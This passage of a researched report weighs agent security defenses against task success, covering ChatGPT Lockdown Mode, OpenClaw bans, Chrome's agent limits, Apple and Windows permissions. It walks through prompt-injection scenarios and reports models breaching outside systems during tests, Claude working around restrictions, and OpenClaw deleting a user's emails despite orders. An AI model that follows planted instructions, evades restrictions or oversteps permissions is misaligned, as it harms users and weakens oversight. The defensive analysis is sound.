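| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log with the same information reduced harmful approvals to 32.5%, and the study was too small to establish that the better layout reduced them further.

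Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful. If only 1 in 100 were, and people approved each kind at the same rate as in the experiment, those using the detailed version would stop about 31 more harmful actions per 10,000 requests. But they would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones and spend 47 more hours deciding. Most users would probably find that excessive for routine work, though it might be worthwhile for bank transfers.

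A compromised agent can also mislead the user through its ordinary work, without requesting permission. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with such an agent. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check, so this protection would again require users to accept interruptions.

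### When a limit blocks the work

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. In 80 of the reports, the problem arose partly because the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval.

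We can't tell from these figures how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many people used it without trouble, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session where nothing went wrong. The reports are more useful for understanding why people gave up their protection.

Some users turned off a protection because it stopped the agent from working. Sandboxes blocked tests, software builds and access to graphics processors. Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox push users to disable it. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

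These individual reports are the most direct evidence in these studies that failed tasks, and not just frequent requests, lead people to remove a defense. But people who kept their sandbox despite some failures had little reason to write about it, so the reports don't show what share of users would give theirs up.

Zhong and colleagues responded by building YoloFS, which makes many file changes reversible so the agent can make them without advance approval. The agent works on a provisional version of the user's files, and the user reviews the changes at the end. The agent still needs the user's permission to read something sensitive, such as a login key, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and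 the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't reverse an email or a payment.

### The choice nobody has tested

No published study appears to have let people choose between an agent that completes more tasks and one that protects them better, so none has measured how much task success users would give up for a given reduction in risk.

The nearest comparison concerns automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire or how long a prison sentence should be. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the US. Some of them chose among systems that were easier to manipulate the more accurate they were. Most preferred the more accurate options: 60% for prison sentences, 68% for medical insurance, 72% for hiring and 74% for mortgages. These figures contradict the paper's own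 summary, which says that people were willing to accept inaccuracy to prevent manipulation.

Applying these percentages to agents would be a mistake, because the most secure option in the survey gave "highly incorrect" results, which is much worse than failing one additional task in every twelve, as CaMeL did in its developers' test. A wrong prison sentence also does more harm than an unsent email, and the person sentenced can't fix it by doing the task by hand.

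Other studies measure what people would pay for privacy:

- *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. The most concerned users valued keeping human reviewers away from their chats at more than $15 a month. Price was still the main reason for 38% of choices.
- In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and on average users of the personalized AI service bid more than the protection was worth to them in money. The consequences of a leak were unusually easy to calculate, which may have raised the bids.

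People might therefore pay for a guarantee they understand, but a monthly fee doesn't stop them from finishing their work. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for web-browsing agents, suggests that failed tasks would be harder to accept than a fee. Its participants wanted control over their data, but many put finishing the task first, and some abandoned careful privacy settings that took too much effort. Participants' trust depended most on how well the agent completed its tasks.

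To test this directly, researchers could give people two versions of the same agent for several weeks, one with a strict defense and one without, and let them switch at any time. They could vary how many tasks the defense causes to fail and record when people turn it off. They would also need to tell participants how much the defense reduces the risk, because most would never see an attack during the trial.

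## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: an optional setting that removes features

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes some features to better protect them against data theft. No experiment has yet asked people to choose between stronger protection and a higher task success rate. Lockdown Mode offers a similar choice, except that users lose whole features instead of having the agent fail at some of their tasks.

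OpenAI announced the mode on February 13 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). At first, only organizations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use it. On June 4 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

### What users lose

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists these restrictions:

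| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research | Off |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, but users can still upload them |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, but can still generate them |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Code can't use the network, even if the user would approve it |

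The mode also limits connected apps, which let ChatGPT use services such as email or a file store. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to these services and changes to data stored there when either conflicts with the mode's protections. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, apps could still use data already copied to OpenAI's systems, because searching the copy sends no request to the outside service. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features stop working.

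People who use ChatGPT to edit drafts would hardly notice these limits, but those who use it to research suppliers and place orders would lose most of what they use it for.

### Stolen data and misleading answers

Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks ChatGPT to compare it with the standard terms on an industry website. An attacker has hidden an instruction on the site for the model to put the contract price in a web address and open it. With live browsing, the request would go to the attacker's server, which would record the price. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can only look for a stored copy of the page, so even if the model follows the instruction, the request never leaves OpenAI's network and the price stays private.

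But the stored copy of the industry website may contain hidden instructions. If the model follows an instruction to describe an unusual clause as standard, the user might sign a bad contract. Lockdown Mode does nothing to prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to receive any data.

Willison (2026) explains the design with what he calls the lethal trifecta: an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and he considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. As with CaMeL, he approves of the defense because it doesn't depend on more AI. But he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

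The limits are deterministic, but OpenAI warns that data could still leave through permitted apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. The protection depends on OpenAI having closed every way out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point got around the mode in 2026 and that OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

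Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, notes that the flaw was in a convenience feature missing from OpenAI's list of restrictions. OpenAI told the researchers on September 18 that it had fixed the flaw, and Check Point published its findings on November 5. Neither company reported any attacks on customers, but it isn't clear how long the flaw had existed. Brinsa likes the trade-off OpenAI offers, but argues that customers who accept a narrower product are entitled to limits that apply everywhere their data can travel. Users of the mode lose features every day, and while a gap in the protection lasts, they lose them without getting the full protection in return.

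The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the mode a band-aid because prompt injection remains unsolved. The mode is still useful to someone who mainly worries about a leaked contract.

### A setting for a few users

In February OpenAI described the mode as "not necessary for most users" and intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. When it opened the mode to personal accounts in June, it described a broader audience of people and teams working with sensitive information, and suggested that they might want the mode only at certain moments. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged the loss of functionality but called the tradeoff worthwhile for people at higher risk.

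Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by clicking its label in that chat. This should make them more willing to keep the mode on otherwise, because they can look up today's news without changing their account settings. But they may turn it off just when a task combines private data with live websites. The mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory on, so an unprotected chat may still draw on details from protected ones.

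Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which has its own sandbox. A developer who turns on Lockdown Mode could easily assume it covers Codex too.

For features that remain available, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. For example, a developer who opens Codex's internet access setting sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards make the feature safe enough for general use.

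The labels don't reduce task success, but they don't block anything either. They appear when a user is deciding whether to turn on a feature, which is a good time to inform them, but they can't help much if the agent reads a planted instruction weeks later. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published evidence on whether the labels change what people choose.

### How administrators assign it

In a workspace that an organization manages, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. A company could assign its legal department to the role but not its marketing department. If someone in the Lockdown Mode role also has a role that permits a restricted feature, the restriction still applies, and a workspace owner has to remove that person from the Lockdown Mode role to restore the feature.

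Connected apps work differently here than on personal accounts. The mode doesn't switch them all off, because some organizations depend on them. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. OpenAI advises them to judge an action partly by who could see its effects:

- **High risk:** any use of an untrusted app, or changes made through a trusted app when an attacker might be able to see them.
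- **Medium risk:** reading from a trusted app, searching company data that an administrator has already indexed, or making changes that only trusted people can see.

Posting to a public forum would fall in the first group, while saving a note in a folder only the legal department can open would fall in the second. OpenAI's guidance has no low-risk category. Even reading from a trusted app can expose confidential data to a model that has also read an attacker's instructions.

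This flexibility makes the mode easier for a company to accept but weakens the guarantee. An administrator who permits a popular app without checking who can see its contents may let data leak out again. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, adds that organizations may need to decide when employees should use the mode, since it removes tools for research and automation.

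### Apple's older Lockdown Mode

Apple has offered iPhone users a similar trade, under the same name, since September 2022. When Apple (2022) announced its Lockdown Mode that July, it described "an extreme, optional protection" for the very few people who face grave, targeted threats. It had in mind spyware that private companies develop for governments. Such spyware can sometimes take over a phone without the owner tapping anything, by exploiting flaws in the software that handles messages or web pages. Lockdown Mode leaves less of that software exposed:

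- Messages blocks most attachments apart from certain images, video and audio, and stops showing link previews.
- The web browser blocks some complex technologies, so certain sites load slowly or don't work properly.
- FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the user hasn't called before.
- The phone doesn't join insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically, and it turns off 2G.

Apple says ordinary calls, plain text messages and emergency features keep working. Users must turn the mode on separately for each device, although Apple prompts them to do so.

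Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024) believe their paper, *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode*, is the first academic study of the mode. Mader used it full time for three months in 2023 and kept a daily journal. For most of that time he noticed few major changes, and early on he wrote that the mode "could as well not be active". A YouTube channel that tried it for two months also reported little inconvenience.

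The problems were occasional but sometimes serious. On a hike, the route map disappeared from a website, and Mader had to rely on a friend to navigate. He could have exempted the site, but Apple's warning discouraged him. Messages wouldn't open PDF or Word files, and the only workaround was to turn off the whole mode. Mader doubted that someone who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on. ChatGPT's switch for a single chat avoids this problem.

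Notifications annoyed him more than most of the missing features did. The phone kept notifying him that it wasn't sharing his screen-time data with his family, and he found no way to stop the messages. He also blamed the mode for problems it hadn't caused, such as when he couldn't buy a transit ticket. People may therefore turn off a defense because of problems that would have occurred anyway.

This is the experience of one computer scientist, whom no government was likely to target. A journalist who receives documents from strangers would run into blocked files and calls far more often, but would also have a stronger reason to put up with them.

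### Attacks on iPhones in Lockdown Mode

Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* quotes the head of Amnesty International's security lab, who had also seen no evidence of one. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reports that the position was the same in August.

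This is a good record over almost four years, though investigators may have missed some attacks and the mode may have few users. The FBI also couldn't get into a Washington Post reporter's seized iPhone, which had Lockdown Mode on, but Mader and colleagues caution that the mode may not have been the reason.

In November the research team Calif posted a video that appeared to show the team breaking into an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) describes the break-in as a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on a phone. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that by November 8 Calif had released no technical details and Apple hadn't responded. The video therefore doesn't show whether a spyware company could do this remotely, but it weakens the claim that nobody has ever broken the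 mode.

### Few users, or few who know about it

Neither OpenAI nor Apple appears to have published how many people use its Lockdown Mode. The "millions" in Jungco's headline are people eligible for ChatGPT's version. Apple's mode is available on the 94.4% of iPhones in use that run iOS 16 or later, but Mader and colleagues decided against a survey partly because they suspected that few people had turned it on.

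Low uptake of Lockdown Mode wouldn't by itself show that people refuse to give up features for security. Someone has to hear of the mode, decide that the threat applies to them and then accept the lost features. If each step stopped half of the at-risk people who reached it, one in eight would be protected. Another one in eight would have refused because of the lost features, and the remaining six would have stopped at an earlier step.

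Many people at risk seem to stop before they turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode. Mader and colleagues interviewed democracy activists and found that many people who could need the mode may not know it exists. They also cite a study in which only 5 of 50 Black Lives Matter activists were worried about hacking or flaws in their devices. The setting is at the bottom of a menu, and users must go through a long explanation, two confirmations, a passcode and a restart to turn it on.

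Even so, offering such a mode only to a few people makes sense for Apple. Commercial spyware is extremely expensive, so attackers choose their targets, and most iPhone owners would lose features to guard against an attack they'll never face. Apple can also identify some of the people at risk. In the summer of 2026 it warned users in 110 countries of suspected spyware attacks, and Citizen Lab relays the advice that recipients turn on Lockdown Mode. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes another round that autumn, whose recipients included a reporter in Turkey who had already received two warnings that year. These warnings direct people who need the mode to it, although the first warning may come too late for some of them.

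The same reasoning is weaker for ChatGPT. An attacker can hide an instruction on a public web page at almost no expense and reach every agent that reads the page. A bookkeeper who connects ChatGPT to clients' email may be at greater risk than a chief executive who uses it to polish speeches, so OpenAI's later emphasis on sensitive data is a better guide to who needs the mode than its earlier emphasis on prominent organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* also concludes that the protection is worth the lost features for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT.

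That bookkeeper would also lose the most, because the live email access that makes ChatGPT useful for the job also exposes the clients. Turning the mode on for everyone would take features away from many people, including some whose chats contain nothing worth stealing. OpenAI leaves it off by default, so people who never change their settings go without it, whatever their risk.

Organizations can partly avoid this problem. An administrator can assign the mode to employees who would never have found it and leave on the few apps their work requires. An organization also has more reason than its employees to accept the lost features, because the data at risk usually belongs to it or its customers.

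## Employers and AI companies that imposed hard limits

During 2026 several employers banned a popular agent from their computers, and two AI companies cut their own models off from the internet. The employers' bans went further than assigning ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode to a company's lawyers, who can still use ChatGPT. Google and Apple built limits on agents into software that other people use. In most of these cases, the people who lost features or time to a limit had not chosen it.

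### OpenClaw on work computers

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It spread in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and MoltBot. It executes commands without supervision and connects to other services, so linking an email account may let it delete mail as well as read it.

*OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026) reports that the project collected 250,000 stars on GitHub in 60 days. A star is a one-click bookmark, so the figure measures interest in the agent rather than use. Security flaws also appeared quickly. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (OECD, 2026) lists one that let outsiders bypass the login check and another that let them plant text in the agent's logs.

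Employers began restricting OpenClaw within weeks. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who in January told the 20 employees of his startup to keep the "unvetted and high-risk" agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Sergey reports that Google and the South Korean internet company Naver also banned it. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that government agencies and state-owned companies in China warned their employees not to install it on office devices.

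In the message, Grad called the agent untested and didn't mention any harm it had caused. An employer has reason to act this early because one employee's mistake can expose everyone's data. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of leaking company files. One user might accept that risk, but in a company with 20 users the chance of at least one leak is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20), and with 500 it is more than 99%. The agent also does more useful work when more people use it, but much of that benefit goes to the employees, while the company has to deal with the leak.

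A ban reduces an agent's task success at work to zero, but the loss doesn't appear in the company's figures because nobody attempts the tasks with it. Sergey thinks bans are the wrong response, and points out that when some companies banned ChatGPT three years earlier, employees kept trying to use it, directly or through other services. He was writing for a security vendor, which has an interest in companies adopting agents and paying to protect them. Still, a ban covers only the devices and accounts that an employer controls, and an employee who moves the work to a home computer may leave the company's data less protected than before.

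### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main email account. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main account it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite commands to stop.

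Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relays Yue's explanation that the main inbox was too large. OpenClaw condensed the long session and apparently lost her instruction in the process, which can also happen in Claude Code. If the test inbox was too small to trigger the problem, the weeks in which the agent behaved well there couldn't have revealed it.

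No attacker was involved, so this was overreach. Yue's only protection was an instruction to the model, which is a probabilistic defense. If she had given the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it, the software would have blocked every deletion, even if the model no longer followed her instruction. The restriction would not have affected this task, because she had asked only for suggestions. It would have become inconvenient later, when she wanted the agent to carry out the deletions she had approved.

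Fortune (2026) writes that the episode made Yue the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. The episode didn't cause the bans, since the OECD's monitor had recorded Meta's restriction a week before the date the AI Incident Database gives for the deletion.

Nvidia and several startups responded to the security problems with safer versions of OpenClaw for companies. Nobody appears to have published usage figures for these versions, so it isn't clear whether people who liked the original would accept a restricted one. An employer that banned the original and later offered staff a sandboxed version could find out by comparing how many used the sandboxed version with how many had asked for the original.

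### AI companies that cut off their own models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that during cybersecurity tests their models had entered the systems of organizations that had not agreed to take part. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that both companies had run the tests without some of the safeguards in their released products.

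Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly but within a narrow scope, because they pursued no aim beyond their assigned exercise and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another probabilistic defense that was part of Anthropic's first response, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

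In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations. At least one action dated from July, before the classifier existed, so the report doesn't show that the classifier failed.

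With Claude Code, Anthropic had done the opposite, replacing approval prompts with a classifier that sometimes misses dangerous actions. Customers had been turning the prompts off and could have moved to a competitor. The internet cut-off affects Anthropic's own researchers, who can't remove it with a command-line option. A Claude Code user who chooses bypass mode mostly risks their own or their employer's files, while a model that escapes during a test can harm strangers, and Anthropic is then responsible for the harm.

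According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI first paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was reacting to the summer's incident and to internal tests suggesting that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of projects then had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work moved first.

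A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, in place of the pause, frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The only drawback OpenAI has described is delay, which lasted two weeks in August, 11 days in the autumn and longer for some projects. Neither company appears to have estimated the effect of the internet cut-offs themselves. They probably reduce realism, because a model that can't reach live websites has to practice on stored or simulated ones. Its developer then learns less about how it will behave on the real web, including whether it will behave safely.

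OpenAI ended both of its training pauses within two weeks, but it still had the internet restriction in place in November. A company can keep an internet cut-off in place for much longer than a pause because the cut-off stops only the part of the work that needs the internet. Both companies imposed their limits only a few months ago, under close public scrutiny, and it is still unknown whether they will keep them once a competitor trains faster without them.

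### Chrome's limits on where an agent can go

Google designed limits for Chrome's agent before a damaging incident forced it to. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out the plan in December 2025, when the agent was still in preview. The plan extends the same-origin policy, a much older rule that stops one website from reading or interacting with another site's content in the same browser. An agent that moves between sites for its user can break that separation if an attacker takes control of it.

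Suppose a user asks the agent to collect the ingredients for a recipe and put them in a grocery cart. Under Google's full design, Chrome puts the recipe site on a list of sites the agent may only read, and the grocery site on a list of sites where it may also click and type. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail and copy the messages, Chrome blocks the agent from opening webmail because it is on neither list. Chrome also hides parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, so the agent never reads instructions planted there.

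Chrome enforces the lists, but a model decides what goes on them. That model doesn't see untrusted web content, so an attacker can't address it directly, but it can still misjudge which sites a task needs. Other checks depend less on a model's judgment:

| What the agent wants to do | How Chrome decides |
|---|---|
| Use a new website | A shielded model judges whether the site is relevant to the task |
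| Open a web address that the model wrote | A fixed rule allows only known, public addresses |
| Visit a banking or medical site | A fixed list of sensitive sites triggers a request to the user |
| Sign in with a saved password | The user must confirm |
| Buy something, pay or send a message | The agent tries to pause for the user's permission, or asks the user to take the last step |

Another model reviews each proposed action and can veto it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The agent then tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. A wrongful veto therefore usually leads to a retry, much as it does in Claude Code's auto mode.

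Parker acknowledges that Google couldn't find the right balance without seeing how the limits affected people's real tasks. It therefore started with a simpler version, without the separate read-only list, and planned to adjust the limits to reduce "unnecessary friction" while improving security. Google doesn't appear to have published how often the limits stop legitimate tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits reduce task success.

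Users had little reason to object to these limits because they had never used a Chrome agent without them. Unlike people who turned off Claude Code's prompts, who knew what they were gaining, a Chrome user whose agent ignores part of a page may not realize that a security rule is responsible. Parker describes no setting that removes the site limits, but anyone who finds them too strict can switch browsers. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) examined seven browsers with agents and found that they differed widely in what they let the agent reach. In the least restrictive, a malicious site that injected a prompt could use the agent to steal content from other sites.

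### Apple and full disk access

A Mac normally stops apps from reading protected data such as the user's messages and mail. Apple created the Full Disk Access permission, which largely lifts this protection, for software such as backup programs. Makers of AI agents found it useful too. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* describes a ChatGPT feature that reads the user's text messages from the database on the disk, without Apple's cooperation.

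In October 2026 Apple announced that it would tighten the Full Disk Access permission. It argued that users often didn't understand what they were exposing and that more capable agents would make the risk worse. It also pointed out that an app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people a user communicates with. Those people have no say in whether the user clicks "allow", so a platform has a reason to intervene even when the user accepts the risk. Apple didn't base the change on any particular theft through the permission.

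Some Mac users feared that Apple would abolish the permission. It made full access harder to grant instead. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, went through the new process in a test version released in November:

1. The user finds the app and adds it to the list by hand. Before, the app was usually on the list already and the user only had to flip a switch.
2. The Mac offers "Choose Folders" as the default button, which limits the app to the folders the user picks.
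3. A user who wants to grant everything clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, and then a separate red button for each kind of data the app could reach.
4. The user turns on full access, enters a password and confirms once more.

Afterwards, a warning sign stays next to the app in the settings. Makers of backup software and of tools for people with disabilities can apply for exemptions.

The process makes the safer choice easier, but users can still grant full access. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users like himself to "happily click through" the warnings and give coding agents full access. He thinks the folder option might increase the use of agents, because people who don't trust an AI company with their whole disk could still give its app one folder. Both predictions are plausible. Apple also left existing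 permissions in place, so the change doesn't protect users who had already given an agent full access.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that testers complained within a day about a menu bar reminder that appears whenever one app controls another. One tester called it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission. The reminder had no dismiss button, but according to Viticci, someone had apparently already found a typed command that turns it off.

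Developers worried more about failed tasks. In the November version, an app couldn't request specific folders or check which ones it had been given. An agent asked to find an invoice might therefore search only the folders it had access to and wrongly report that the invoice didn't exist. Tsai, who develops Mac software, also wanted a read-only option so that he wouldn't have to ask for more access than his app needs. This option would let an agent read files but not delete them, the kind of limit that would have protected Yue's inbox.

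Apple's own assistant, Siri, has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't go through the same permission process. Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging people from giving competitors that access. Apple bears almost none of the burden of the new steps, since other companies have to explain them to customers and deal with the tasks that fail.

Apple revised the design less than three weeks later. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes a feature called Private Folders, which lets an app ask for the specific sensitive folders it needs. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) adds that the request shows users how many emails they could expose. The change addresses part of the developers' complaint and gives users a concrete fact to weigh when they decide.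 In early December the whole system was still in testing, so most Mac users had not yet seen it.

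## Windows and browser warnings that people dismissed

Apple is still testing its extra steps for Full Disk Access, so nobody knows how many Mac users will click through them. But Microsoft measured how people responded to the older permission prompts in Windows Vista, and researchers did the same for security warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Most home PCs had a single account with administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole system. Before Vista, every program started from such an account received those rights too, so a virus could turn off the firewall. Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). Programs now started with ordinary rights, even on an administrator's account, as Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi explained in *User Account Control* (2008). If a program needed more rights, for example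 to install software or change the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. The dimmed screen kept malicious software from imitating the prompt.

Many prompts followed directly from something the user had just done. One person complained that Vista kept asking "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, compared with a third after its first major update. A session ran from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149.

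Software makers brought about much of this decline. Many programs had needed administrator rights only because they stored their settings in a part of Windows meant for the system. The Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009) that their makers could usually fix this with minor changes. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes David Cross, a manager who worked on UAC, as saying that Microsoft added it "to annoy users", so that software makers would stop requiring administrator rights. Users put up with the interruptions while other companies fixed their products. Some of the decline in prompts probably occurred because people install programs and change settings most when a computer is new.

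Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts at first and 91% after the update, compared with 97% for Claude Code. The rate didn't fall even though prompts had become less common. People may have kept approving prompts out of habit, as Fathi feared, or nearly all the remaining requests may have been harmless. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in detail why a prompt had appeared, which makes habit more plausible.

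Even so, most people left UAC on. A computer magazine editor had written that most users turned it off within moments. Microsoft replied with *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), which reported data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

By comparison, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. But the setting that turned off Vista's prompts was harder to find, and Vista prompted users much less often than Claude Code's manual mode does.

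### How Windows 7 loosened the prompts

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) describes four settings for prompts in Windows 7, released in 2009, ranging from a prompt for every system change, as in Vista, to no prompts. By default, Windows prompted users only when a program from outside Windows tried to make a change. Microsoft's preliminary data indicated 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* (2009). Microsoft also redesigned the prompts, and in tests of the new designs, 83% of participants could explain why one had appeared.

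Russinovich writes that an early goal for Vista was an impermeable barrier between ordinary programs and those with administrator rights. Microsoft gave this up because of its effects on usability and existing software. Malicious software could get around the prompt that remained, for instance by swapping an installer for a harmful file of the same name before the user approved it. Such software could also exploit the automatic approvals in Windows 7, but Russinovich argued that the looser default was no less secure against it because it could already get around Vista's prompt.

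Microsoft refused a common request to let users list programs that could skip the prompt, much as Claude Code users write standing rules. Russinovich objected that software makers would have their installers add their own programs to the list instead of fixing them.

Turning UAC off removed other protections along with the prompts, including one that restricted Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* therefore suggests turning off only the prompts and leaving the rest of UAC running. Agent developers could likewise let users turn off approval requests without turning off the sandbox.

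Better engineering can also reduce the number of approval requests, as it did when software makers changed their programs for Vista. Prudentia needed fewer approvals because its model planned around the policies. But engineering can't always remove an agent's request. Many of the programs that set off Vista's prompts had no real need for administrator rights, while an agent that pays an invoice from an email has to act on untrusted data.

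### 25 million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that people saw during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. It covered malware warnings, about sites that could infect the computer; phishing warnings, about sites that trick people into giving up passwords; and certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. A certificate warning can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has made a mistake, such as letting the certificate expire.

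The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Many security experts had believed that people ignore nearly all warnings, partly because of laboratory studies. In two of these studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning much like the one in the table. In one of the two, 46% of participants said they did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's study of paid testers may have the same bias.

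False alarms probably explain much of the difference in how often people click through each kind of warning. Malware and phishing warnings come from a list of dangerous sites that is almost always right. Certificate warnings are much less reliable. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. Even malware warnings lose credibility on a familiar site. Chrome showed one if a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that this is why the click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week.

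Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. For Chrome's malware warnings, Linux users clicked through less often than Windows users. Still, the phishing result is a reason not to assume that developers will handle a coding agent's warnings more carefully than other people would.

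### What design changed

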